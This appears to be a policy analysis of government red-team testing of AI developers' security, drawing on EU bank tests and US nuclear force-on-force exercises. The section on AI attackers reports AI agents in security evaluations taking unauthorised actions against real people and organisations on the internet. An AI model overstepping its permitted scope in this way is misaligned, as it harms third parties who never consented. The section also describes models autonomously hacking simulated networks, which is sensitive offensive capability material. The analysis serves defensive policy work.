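Rules of engagement are the written limits of an authorised attack. According to Sinha and colleagues, they set the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, what is off limits, and the legal protection for testers who act in good faith. The company and the red team write them together. None of the proposals for AI developers includes a draft, so the best models come from European banking. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a method for attacking financial firms with their permission, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) makes much of it binding.

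The agreement would first set the targets. A European bank chooses which of its critical functions the test will cover, and the authority overseeing the test checks decisions that could make it less effective. The testers then try to reach systems or data agreed in advance. An AI developer might choose the server that holds its weights and the accounts that can edit training data. It would probably exclude anything whose failure could hurt outsiders, such as a service that hospitals use. Customers' conversations are harder to exclude, because a spy would want them. The testers could stop once they had shown that they could open the database.

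The ECB lists activities that need a legal review, including collecting staff passwords, sending people into the company under a false identity, and deceiving staff by email, by telephone or in person. A company also cannot consent on an engineer's behalf to attacks on the engineer's personal email or home network, which a spy might try first.

European tests partly address this with a "leg-up". If the testers get stuck, the company can give them access or information, provided the authority agrees. Testers could ask for an engineer's work login rather than hack the engineer's home router, then carry on as though they had stolen it. The company would learn what a thief could do with the login, but not how hard it is to steal.

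Cloud companies and other suppliers also have to give their own consent. Testers could attack the accounts that a developer rents, but not the host's underlying machines, which other customers may share. A host might reasonably be wary if five developers each asked to send a red team. The European rules allow pooled tests, in which several firms take part and one of them handles the documents and the shared risks. Developers that use the same host could do something similar.

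Another decision is who inside the company knows about the test. In a European test, which has a codename, only a "control team" knows. This team should be as small as possible and have access to the management board. The security staff who defend the network do not know, since they would be more alert than usual. If one of them spots the intruders, the authority's test managers can agree to tell that person about the test. An American test would need a similar arrangement with the FBI. Otherwise, a developer might report the test as a foreign break-in, and agents might spend weeks investigating the NSA's own work.

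Somebody must also be able to stop the attack. Under Article 11 of the European rules, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, the head of the control team may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that put data, equipment or important services at risk, including those of outside IT suppliers. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the test can continue with attackers and defenders working together. An AI developer would need the same power to suspend a test, but its control team might be tempted to use it just as the testers approached the model weights, so the organisers should probably require a written reason.

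### Live systems or replicas

TIBER-EU tests run on a bank's live systems. The ECB acknowledges that this could crash them or cause data to be lost or disclosed, so it requires strict risk management and holds testers to demanding standards.

Banerjee and Aarne would instead use a replica for attempts to corrupt a model, though they are "not confident" that this is realistic enough. They are right to doubt it, because a copy built for the test is unlikely to contain the forgotten accounts and hurried workarounds that accumulate in a working company, and its defenders would have no other work to distract them.

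The preference for replicas doesn't extend to the intelligence teams' break-ins, where the case for using live systems is stronger. A company can usually restore a crashed server, but it might not discover for months that someone had altered its training data.

To test whether its model weights could be stolen, a company could let the testers attack its real network but have them target a decoy. It could fill a file the size of the weights with random numbers, store it behind the same protections, and tell only the control team which file was real. If the testers got the decoy out, they would have shown that a thief could take the weights, without creating a second copy that a real spy could steal from the testers.

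### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run mock attacks on privately operated power plants since 1991. According to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the NRC tested each plant this way about every eight years before the attacks of September 2001, and now does so every three years. In 2005, Congress set three years as the maximum interval. The law (U.S. Code, 2014) also requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest and make sure operators correct serious defects.

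The NRC requires plants to be able to stop only the attackers defined in its "design basis threat", which specifies their characteristics, equipment and tactics. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how exercises test this. Inspectors study the site, run drills on a model of it and write attack scenarios with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock force with simulated weapons then tries to reach, and pretend to destroy, enough safety equipment that a real attack would damage the reactor core. The operator knows the date in advance because it has to provide two sets of guards, one to fight the mock attackers and one to keep protecting the plant.

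The inspectors spend two separate weeks on site, two weeks apart. Between visits, the operator can challenge any part of a scenario that it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat, according to a 2026 background paper by NRC staff. In 2025 the NRC judged two of 33 exercises ineffective. Its staff also wrote that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a plant's security plans, which is a good argument for testing an AI company with attacks as well as reviewing its plans.

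The NRC said in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, which it last reviewed in 2020, that it knew of no other federal regulator that ran such exercises at private sites.

The NRC's force-on-force testing of nuclear plants is also about to become weaker. In April 2026 the commissioners decided that, after the cycle ending in 2028, the NRC would watch a single exercise run by the operator instead of conducting its own (Safford, *Staff Requirements* memorandum, 2026). Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the change in Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026), saying that the NRC would still choose the target and that operators would add realism because they know their plants better.

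The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes in its critical history of the programme, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, that the nuclear industry had wanted to run its own exercises since before 2001. Captain Orrik, who opposed the idea inside the NRC at the time, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Groom is probably right that operators can suggest more realistic ways in, but an operator that helps plan the break-in also knows where to expect it. The advocacy group calls the new policy "legally dubious". The law does require the NRC to conduct the evaluations, but it doesn't specify who must design the exercises.

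### Compulsory tests of European banks

In May 2018, the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a red-team testing method that national authorities could choose to adopt (ECB, 2025). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in December 2022, requires financial firms that authorities select to undergo this kind of test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Authorities can excuse a firm if its size or the maturity of its systems doesn't justify such a complex and risky test.

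An outside intelligence company first studies the bank and the attackers most likely to target it, which typically takes about four weeks. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. Afterwards they and the defenders replay the attack together, and may try routes that the testers had no time for. Banks that the authorities class as significant must always hire outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff, but must hire outsiders for every third test.

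The authority stays involved throughout and ideally assigns at least two test managers. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let these managers also supervise the bank during the test, so the bank has less reason to hide things from them.

### What would suit an AI developer

| | Nuclear plants, until 2028 | European banks | Banerjee and Aarne | Nevo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
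| Basis for consent | Legal duty | Legal duty for selected firms; others can volunteer | Volunteers, with possible compulsion in year three | Not stated |
| Frequency | Every three years | At least every three years | "Periodic" | Quarterly |
| Attackers | Mock force managed by the industry, with military advisers | Hired testers, or in-house staff at less significant firms | Intelligence teams and security firms | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA |
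| Defenders warned | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Setting | Real plant, simulated weapons | Live systems | Replicas for tampering | Not stated |
| Power to suspend | NRC, under a heightened threat | Head of the control team | Not stated | Not stated |

The nuclear industry manages the mock forces, subject to NRC oversight, and European financial firms hire or employ their testers. Neither system uses an intelligence agency as the attacker, so they support a civilian-led programme more than they support Nevo's, although a bank's testers can't be expected to have the NSA's tools.

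The small control team, the leg-ups and the joint replay would transfer easily to an AI company. A developer and its testers could also adopt one of RAND's grades of attacker as their design basis threat, which would settle in advance whether a particular method was fair. Keeping the test managers apart from the officials who decide how to treat a company's models would also work, and could reassure developers who fear that a poor result will count against them elsewhere.

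Advance warning would mostly not carry over to tests of AI developers. A spy stealing files relies on going unnoticed, so a test that the defenders expect would not show whether they would catch a real one. The exception is a break-in at a data centre with armed guards, who could shoot a tester if surprised. The company could warn those guards without telling its network defenders.

The three-year interval also looks too long. The ECB chose it because the tests are expensive and laborious, but a developer might replace its models several times and open a new data centre between tests. Nevo's schedule would mean 12 exercises in the same period, which is too many, because each would be no longer than a bank's test and would leave little time for repairs. A thorough test every year or two, with smaller ones after major changes, would be easier to defend.

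Any schedule also needs to allow postponement in an emergency. After September 2001, the NRC suspended its exercises until February 2003 because guards were already on the highest alert and its own staff were overstretched. A developer fighting off a real intruder would have just as good a reason to postpone, even though it would urgently need to know where else it was vulnerable.

The regulator is the hardest part of the nuclear and banking schemes to copy. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and European banks answer to supervisors. American AI developers need no licence to train a model, and the June 2026 order ruled out using its testing process to create a licensing requirement. Without a new law, the main penalty for refusing a test would be losing government business.

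### Whether only the strongest would volunteer

A voluntary programme may attract the companies that expect to do well and miss those that most need testing. Volunteering also takes staff time that rivals can spend on their models. If the two best-defended developers joined the pilot, officials could greatly overestimate how secure the industry is.

Banerjee and Aarne's plan implies the reply that a pilot serves a different purpose, which is to show that an intelligence agency can attack an AI company without damaging it or stealing its secrets. Nobody has shown this publicly, and few companies would accept mandatory tests until someone does. A well-defended volunteer also makes a good test of the attackers, who would learn little about their own abilities by breaking into a poorly defended company.

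European experience supports this. The European Commission drew on earlier TIBER-EU tests when it set the 12-week minimum and recommended at least two managers for each test. But Banerjee and Aarne allow two years, while almost seven passed between the first version of TIBER-EU and the detailed rules for compulsory tests, even though the financial sector already had regulators.

The reply fails if the test never becomes compulsory, and companies can weaken even an established legal duty, as the nuclear industry did when it won control of its own exercises. Agencies could make the third year more credible by writing the test into new contracts from the start, with a date on which it takes effect. That would still leave out a developer with poor defences, no large federal contract and no designation as critical infrastructure, though its weights might be just as valuable to a foreign state.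 Only a law that defined frontier developers by what they build or spend would be sure to cover it.

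## Who would see the findings and who would have to fix them

Someone has to decide who may read a red team's report. A full account of how the team reached a developer's weights would help a thief, at least until the company has fixed the flaws. But if hardly anyone can read it, the engineers can't make the repairs, and customers and officials have no reason to feel safer. The two main proposals for government attack tests deal with this problem in a few sentences. The bills in Congress contain more detailed secrecy rules, but these cover advice and intelligence rather than test results.

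### What the proposals would keep secret

Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results to avoid "creating roadmaps for adversaries". Participating companies would receive anonymised lessons, so that one company's test could improve the others' defences. Banerjee and Aarne don't specify who would write the lessons, how soon companies would get them or whether the tested company could object to the wording.

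Proponents cite Eligible Receiver as a precedent for a secret test that led to reform. In that classified 1997 exercise, an NSA team attacked the Pentagon's networks, and proponents credit the findings with prompting the creation of what became US Cyber Command. But the Pentagon ran those networks and could order the repairs itself. In a test of an AI developer, the government would control the report on a network run by the company.

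Nevo doesn't say who would see the findings. In a separate recommendation on counterintelligence, Nevo asks the government to speed up security clearances for key industry staff so that agencies can share secrets with them. Those clearances would also let a few people at each company read a classified test report. Engineers without clearances could work from a summary separated from the secret details by "tear lines", a method included in the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill (S. 4615).

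The House playbook bill and the Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* both separate unclassified advice from an optional classified annex. Each bill's final report to Congress would also have two unclassified versions, one for relevant people, including some in the private sector, and one for the public. The sponsors apparently thought that some unclassified material could be shared with a company's security staff but should not be published. Lessons from attack tests would often fall into that category. The law that passed in December 2025, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, has no such separation.

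S. 4615 has the most developed protections for information that companies disclose, in its pilot on sharing intelligence with AI companies. Anything a company told the government under the pilot would be exempt from public-records requests and would keep any trade-secret protection. A developer would want the same protections before letting a red team document its weaknesses, but the bill's exemption covers only the pilot, so an attack-testing programme would need its own.

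In overseeing unreleased models, the administration has rejected or pulled back several, according to Constantin's summary of the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Without public reporting, outsiders can't tell whether officials made those decisions consistently, and they would have the same difficulty with secret attack tests.

### What each reader needs

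The company's security team needs nearly all the findings, including the attackers' route and timing, the accounts they used and the alarms that failed to go off. If the attackers won't reveal a zero-day, the team at least has to know which machine it let them into, so it can add another barrier. The team should also keep the report off the ordinary company network. OpenAI reportedly left one serious flaw open for months after recording it in internal documents, where a spy could have read about it.

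The board has to know what the testers could have taken or altered, what the repairs will cost and which repairs are late. It does not need to know how the testers got in. A board could act on two sentences: "The testers reached our newest model's weights in nine weeks. Closing the route they used will cost $40 million and take until March."

Other developers need a description of the flaw and the fix, but not the name of the company where the red team found it. They need the warning within days if the flaw is in software they all use. A general warning about one company's badly configured login system can wait until that company has fixed it.

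A regulator would need a list of the serious findings, the deadlines for fixing them and proof that the fixes worked. Its staff could read the full report on the company's premises instead of keeping a copy that someone might steal. American AI developers have no such regulator, so the programme would first have to give some agency this job.

Congress mainly needs to know how many companies took part in the programme, which ones refused, how many serious repairs are overdue and what the tests cost. The companies' names could go in a classified annex for the intelligence committees. The committees would depend on the agencies to be frank, which they can't take for granted. The House Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill would prohibit intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the committees.

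A bank that uses a model to write software will worry most about tampering. It could make do with knowing when the developer was last tested, how strong the attack was and whether any serious finding about tampering remains unresolved. The developer could share this information under a confidentiality agreement.

Investors are harder to satisfy privately, because listed companies have to tell them about major risks. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) noted that Anthropic had disclosed a confidential filing for a stock-market listing. A developer's lawyers would want to settle before the test what the developer could disclose about a classified result.

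The public needs the least detail, perhaps only whether capable outsiders test the developers and whether the developers fix serious flaws on time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports how many exercises it judged ineffective across the whole industry. A similar total would work less well for five AI developers, because "one of five failed" would put all of them under suspicion.

### Between full secrecy and publication

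| Option | What readers would learn | Main drawback | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the attackers reached their goal | Means little unless readers know how strong the attack was | No proposal |
| Level reached | The strongest grade of attack the company withstood, such as OC3 | Shows a state roughly how much effort it would need | No proposal |
| Count of critical findings, with repair dates | How much is wrong and whether repairs are on time | A more thorough test makes the company look worse | No proposal |
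| Confidential report to an oversight body | Full details for the body, and only its assurance for everyone else | Outsiders have to trust the body | No proposal for test results; the 2025 bills require reports to Congress on guidance |
| Anonymised lessons | Common weaknesses and fixes, for participating companies | Readers may guess the source | Banerjee and Aarne |

Another option is to publish the report with the method removed. Harris and Harris did something like this after their data centre visit, publishing estimates of what an attack would cost and how long recovery would take but blacking out the method. Readers could see that the problem was serious without learning how to carry out the attack.

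The most useful thing a company could publish is probably a count of the flaws found, with repair dates and the share repaired on time. Suppose a three-month test at one developer finds 12 critical flaws, and the company fixes 11 by the deadline. A three-week test at another developer finds four, and the company fixes two by the deadline. The second company looks better by the number of flaws found, but it fixed only 50 percent of them on time, compared with 92 percent at the first. Companies could still argue about which flaws count as critical, so someone else should decide.

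The count would show a foreign intelligence service that some flaws had not been fixed, but not where to find them. This is a fairly small loss of secrecy. Anthropic has already disclosed something similar by stating which attacks by states its safeguards aren't meant to stop.

If each company could choose what to reveal, those that did well would announce it, and people would draw conclusions about the rest. If four of five developers published good results, the fifth would gain little from having its report classified. Having all of them publish the same facts on the same date would be fairer.

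Companies might also advertise that they had taken part. Under S. 4615, participation in the bill's intelligence pilot is not a government certification or endorsement. A testing programme could adopt the same clause and still let companies publish their repair records.

### How anonymous a lesson can be

Anonymity would be weakest at the start of Banerjee and Aarne's programme, when only one or two companies would take part. With two, each would know that any lesson it didn't recognise came from the other, and with one, there would be no other participant to share the lessons with.

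Banerjee and Aarne expect three to five participants by the end of the second year. A company reading another participant's lesson could rule itself out, which would leave two to four possible sources. Technical details could narrow the list further. A lesson about a chip that only one developer uses would identify that developer, and engineers who had changed jobs might recognise their former employer's systems.

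Keeping a developer anonymous in the findings would protect its reputation more than its model weights. Rivals who learned the name could use it to win customers or embarrass the company. A foreign intelligence service would hardly need the name. If it obtained a detailed lesson, it could try the same route at all five developers in random order and would reach the right one on the third attempt on average, possibly sooner if several had the same flaw.

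To protect the model weights, the organisers would have to omit the steps of the attack from the findings they share and, where possible, wait for the repair before sharing them. They could tell other developers to check whether former employees' accounts can still open model files, without describing how the testers found such an account. Although this would still give a spy a hint, defenders would know what to check.

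Banerjee and Aarne also want the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where five developers, four data centre operators and several security agencies would exchange warnings. They don't propose sending red-team lessons through it, but mixing those lessons with reports of real incidents would make it harder to guess which company they came from. The improvement would be modest, since two of the nine companies on their list belong to Google and a lesson about training methods would still point to one of the developers.

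The centre could also solve a legal problem. Competitors can get into trouble under antitrust law for exchanging sensitive business information. Banerjee and Aarne say the existing protections for sharing information about cyber threats don't necessarily cover attacks such as data poisoning, and they want the department to create an explicit protection for these exchanges. Without one, lawyers might stop a company from sharing the lessons that the tampering tests were supposed to produce.

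### Deadlines, retests and refusals

Of these authors, only Nevo calls for compulsory repairs, in the phrase "rapid remediation of critical findings", but Nevo doesn't define "critical", set a deadline, name anyone to check the work or specify a penalty. Banerjee and Aarne don't propose a duty to repair or a retest of repairs, but they hope that the exercises will create "institutional momentum" for reform. None of the bills would require a developer to follow the NSA's advice.

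Deadlines would need to vary with the flaw. A company might reasonably have 30 days to correct its own software. If it has to rebuild part of a data centre, it could take a temporary measure within days, such as moving its newest weights or limiting access to them, and agree on a later date for the permanent repair. The company knows best how long the work will take, but it has a reason to ask for extra time. The programme's organiser could therefore also consult the testers, who know how dangerous the flaw is but may underestimate the work, before setting the date in writing.

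If a flaw is in a supplier's product, the developer has to wait for the supplier to fix it, and the supplier may have many other fixes to make first. S. 4615 would have the NSA assess whether handling AI flaws through the government's existing disclosure process would produce an "unduly large volume" of notifications to suppliers. A red team that used AI to find hundreds of flaws could also overwhelm a developer's engineers, so its report should rank the flaws.

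The original attackers are well placed to retest a repair because they can repeat their route quickly. But they may check only that route and miss a new one opened by the repair or a similar flaw nearby. It would be sensible for the original team to check each critical repair and a different team to carry out the next full test. The organiser, rather than the company, should decide when a finding is closed.

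If a company refuses to make a repair, the organiser's options depend on how the company agreed to the test. An agency could withhold payment or decline to renew a contract, if the contract allowed it. A law could impose fines. A company that volunteered is harder to penalise, but it could agree beforehand that the organiser would tell its board when a critical repair was 30 days overdue and tell the congressional intelligence committees at 90 days. The organiser should publicise the refusal only as a last resort, because announcing that a serious flaw is still unfixed would encourage spies to look for it.

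A refusal might also be reasonable, since the repair could halt the company's research for months to close a route that only a top-priority state operation would use. The board is the natural choice to decide whether to accept the risk, but it would tend to accept more than the public would want because, by Nevo's own argument, a developer bears only part of the harm from a breach. The company should need outside approval to leave a critical flaw in place.

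## What a programme would cost and who would pay

Most proposals for government teams to test AI developers by attacking them include no cost estimate. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises but gives no budget. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to fund their exercises but don't name a sum. The main exception is Miyazono's proposed $250 million pilot, which would spend $20 million on getting into companies' systems.

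### What the published figures would buy

The larger sums in these proposals mostly pay for something other than attacks on developers.

| Figure | What it would pay for | Attacks on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Miyazono's pilot on sleeper agents | In part |
| At least $84 million a year | CAISI, as IAPS and IFP propose | No, mostly model tests |
| $37 million to $50 million | A proof of concept for IFP's secure computing cluster | No, building |
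| $277 million to $345 million | An enterprise-scale version of that cluster | No, building |
| Tens of billions | Nevo's full-scale SL5 data centres | No, building |

The last figure, "tens of billions" of dollars, is the easiest to mistake for the cost of testing, because the same essay also proposes the quarterly attacks. $20 billion, about the least that phrase could mean, would fund a testing programme costing $50 million a year for 400 years.

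### An illustrative budget

RAND's attacker categories allow a rough estimate of what testing might cost. The table applies the upper budgets for OC4 and OC5 operations to five developers. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has quoted them as a price.

| Programme | Calculation | Cost | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One OC4 operation per developer each year | 5 × $10 million | Up to $50 million a year | About 500 |
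| Four OC4 operations per developer each year | 20 × $10 million | Up to $200 million a year | About 2,000, if each operation lasts a year |
| One OC5 operation per developer | 5 × $1 billion | Up to $5 billion in total | About 5,000 for several years |

The second programme has 20 exercises, the same number as Nevo's quarterly schedule if that schedule applies to each developer separately. The same 500 people could carry out all 20 by spending three months on each, and the cost might then be closer to $50 million. But each exercise would get only a quarter of the work that goes into a typical OC4 operation.

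The OC4 figures may also be too low for an American team. A budget of $10 million for 100 people leaves $100,000 each for a year's pay, equipment and travel. If experienced testers with security clearances cost $300,000 each, one operation would cost $30 million and five $150 million. The OC5 budget is higher per person, at $250,000 a year over four years.

The US could afford either version of the yearly OC4 programme. RAND notes that the Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. A $50 million programme would be about 1.4 percent of the operations budget. Five OC5 tests spread over four years would cost $1.25 billion a year, about a third of that budget, which is hard to justify to test five companies.

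### Why an agency's next attack is cheaper

An agency that already owns its tools could spend much less than these totals, because it can use the same tools many times. People often price an attack by adding up everything it requires, without accounting for this reuse. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 flaw in the Chrome browser. If an agency uses the flaw in ten operations, each accounts for $50,000 of the purchase price. An eleventh operation, against a consenting AI developer, adds almost nothing to the agency's spending. A consultancy that bought the flaw for a single test would have to recover the full $500,000 from its client.

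The agency loses this advantage if the test exposes the flaw and the software's maker fixes it. Suppose the agency had planned to use the flaw against ten more foreign targets. It could buy a replacement for another $500,000, but until it found one it might learn nothing from those targets. The testing budget would include neither the lost flaw nor the lost intelligence, because the agency paid for the flaw years ago and nobody records a price for intelligence that it failed to collect.

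AI may be making this sacrifice smaller by shortening the time before secret flaws are found and fixed. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes remarks that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), prepared for a speech in November. Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Giving up a flaw that AI tools still miss would remain a large sacrifice.

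### What the company would pay

Even if the government paid the testers, the company would still have costs. It would need a control team, lawyers, and engineers to answer the testers' requests. If ten people spent half their time on a year-long test and each cost the company $500,000 a year, the total would be $2.5 million. The defenders would also spend time chasing intruders who turned out to be testers, though some of that would be useful practice.

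Stopping work could cost far more. Harris and Harris valued the AI data centre they visited at $2 billion. If its useful life were four years, each idle day would waste about $1.4 million, and a week's shutdown would cost almost as much as an OC4 operation.

The worst accident would be a ruined training run, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be "financially catastrophic" to restart. Even Gemini Ultra, now an old model, reportedly cost about as much to train as 20 OC4 operations. Testing on a replica avoids most of this risk, but someone would have to pay for the extra computing cluster. Banerjee and Aarne don't say who would compensate a company for an accident, and the company's lawyers would probably insist on settling that before allowing a test on a live run.

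Fixing the weaknesses a red team finds could easily cost more than the red team's attack. Some of the expense is lost productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection at ISL4 or ISL5 to change how a company operates, with government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company that wants protection from states needs these measures whether or not a red team attacks it, so it would be misleading to count all of this as a cost of testing. The test adds the cost of making the changes sooner or in a hurry.

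### Three ways to pay

The main argument for government funding is Nevo's point that a developer bears only part of the harm from a breach. DARPA (2026) gives a similar reason for AI Forge, a national security research forum it runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. DARPA says companies don't focus on problems with no immediate commercial payoff, so those problems are underfunded.

Government funding would make the red team more independent of the developer it tests. But if the test were free, a developer might cut its own testing budget and wait for the NSA to find mistakes that a consultancy could have found cheaply. To prevent this, the programme could require a recent commercial test before it sent in a government team. Congress might also cut the funding halfway through a year-long operation.

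Companies could instead pay for their own tests, as European banks do when they hire outside testers. Anthropic has suggested that regulation apply to developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For such a developer, one OC4 operation a year at $10 million would take at most 1 percent of that budget, and four would take up to 4 percent. An OC5 operation would cost $250 million a year for four years, a quarter of a $1 billion research budget, so few companies would willingly pay for one.

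A company that chooses its own red team may pick a lenient one. The organisers could avoid this by charging every developer a flat annual fee and choosing the teams themselves. They could charge extra for a retest when a company misses a repair deadline, to encourage it to finish on time. But charging for each finding would be a mistake, because it would give companies a reason to hide things from the testers.

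A third possibility is for developers to share the costs. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers support, has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in just under three years, according to Meserole. Competitors can therefore pool money for security, but this total would pay for only about one OC4 operation.

The US government and outside employers can also split the cost of borrowed staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis and highlights this option. Borrowing staff could ease the shortage of testers, since LawAI finds that most US experts in AI security work outside government and that existing hiring and clearance rules make it hard to bring them in quickly. IAPS proposes a reserve of experts who already have clearances. Both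 plans are for emergencies, but a testing programme could draw on the same people, provided it didn't send a developer's employees to attack a competitor's systems.

The fairest way to split the cost may depend on which attacker the test imitates. A developer gains a great deal from keeping out criminal gangs, so it could pay for a test at OC3, which would cost up to $1 million. The government could pay the other $9 million or so needed to imitate a state at OC4, because the public gets much of the benefit. The developer would normally pay for repairs, but there is a case for a subsidy where only a state could exploit the weakness. Developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary mistakes as state-only weaknesses, so the testers should decide which repairs qualify.

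### What AI attackers can do, and for how much

All these estimates assume that people do most of the attacking. AI models can now do some of that work. The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has models attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Although these exercises test the models themselves, they give some idea of what a red team could automate.

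Models improved very quickly during 2026. The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best run by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the steps in around ten hours, for about $80. By May, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

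AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

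The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More importantly for this purpose, no security team was watching the network, whereas a foreign intelligence service has to avoid being noticed for months.

### Cheaper tests or stronger enemies

At $50 a run, a developer could attack a copy of its own network 1,000 times for $50,000, or 0.5 percent of an OC4 budget. It could repeat the test after every major change instead of waiting a year. AI also helps commercial teams find new flaws. Meserole told Congress that by the summer of 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent had found roughly 20 zero-days in widely used open-source software. If a consultancy can do the same, it has less need of the NSA's collection of zero-days.

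*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more attacks by AI agents since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A cheap automated test should catch many such weaknesses.

But attackers can buy the same help. AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a criminal gang could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. The NCSC says AI is already reducing attackers' costs, and some of the software attackers use was originally built for red teams. Defenders may benefit less. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

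This also complicates RAND's scale, which partly defines attackers by their staff and budgets. A $10 million operation can probably achieve more now than when RAND published the scale in 2024. A red team that copied the OC4 methods of 2024 might therefore be cheap, but it would no longer imitate a state accurately.

AI also can't do all the work. It can help write a convincing message, but a state may also want someone to take a job at the company or walk into its data centre. If 60 of the 100 people in an OC4 operation attacked networks and AI took over 90 percent of their work, the team would still need 46 people. If costs fell in proportion, the operation would cost $4.6 million instead of $10 million. But a foreign state could keep all 100 people and use the time saved to attack harder, and a red team would have to do the same to match it.

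Some of the savings would also go on supervision. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. A developer can consent only to attacks on itself, so a red team that used AI would need strong technical barriers and people ready to stop the AI at any hour.

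For now, AI seems likely to make network testing cheap enough for developers to pay for frequent tests themselves. It does much less to lower the cost of imitating a spy service's human and physical operations, and public money would probably do the most good there.

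## What a passed or failed test would show

A developer fails a test if the red team reaches its target, such as the model weights, and passes if the team runs out of time first. A failed test proves that there is at least one way to reach the target, while a passed test proves only that this particular team didn't find a way in, or couldn't use it, in the time it had. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, states the general rule that observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that it is secure.

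This asymmetry also makes red teams better at showing a developer which defences to add than which expensive ones it could safely drop. A single break-in can disprove a company's claim that its defences are sufficient, but no test can disprove a claim that a particular defence is necessary, because a system that survives one attack without that defence might not survive the next.

### How much a run of clean tests can prove

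Unsuccessful attacks do count for something if there are enough of them. Suppose every operation has the same chance of success, p, and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that n operations in a row all fail is then (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a statistician rules out any value of p that would give such a run of failures less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest value left is:

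p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Nevo's quarterly exercises amount to four tests a year. If a company passed all four, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of similar attacks would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, so about half of such attacks could still steal its weights.

| Tests in a row without a break-in | Time needed at four a year | Highest success rate still consistent with the results |
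|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 95% |
| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
| 12 | 3 years | 22% |
| 20 | 5 years | 14% |
| 59 | Almost 15 years | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But a foreign state can try more than once. If the true rate were 22%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of four similar operations would succeed.

A break-in proves that the company has a weakness, but it too gives little information about how often an attacker could exploit it. If one of four tests ends in a break-in, the same method shows only that the true success rate is above about 1.3%.

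In practice the tests would be neither independent nor equally strong. A team that overlooks a forgotten server in January may well overlook it again in April. If all four tests repeated each other, they would provide no more evidence than one, and the limit would go back up to 95%. Between tests, the company also repairs flaws, hires people and opens data centres, so some earlier results describe defences it no longer has. Attackers change too, and AI models improved so quickly at hacking during 2026 that a pass in January might mean little by December.

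Combining results from several companies would give a larger sample. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), supports statistical methods that combine data from independent tests. Four clean tests at each of five AI developers would lower the limit to 14%, but only for the average across the five. A developer whose weights were stolen in half of all attacks would still have a 6% chance of passing its own four tests.

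The formula also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, so the red team's strength matters a great deal. Suppose experts think a developer's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong, and that a state-grade team would get through weak defences 80% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If that team fails once, the chance that the defences are weak falls from 50% to 18%. A less capable team might get through weak defences 30% of the time and strong ones 5% of the time. If that team fails once, the chance falls only to 42%.

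### Where a test differs from a real attack

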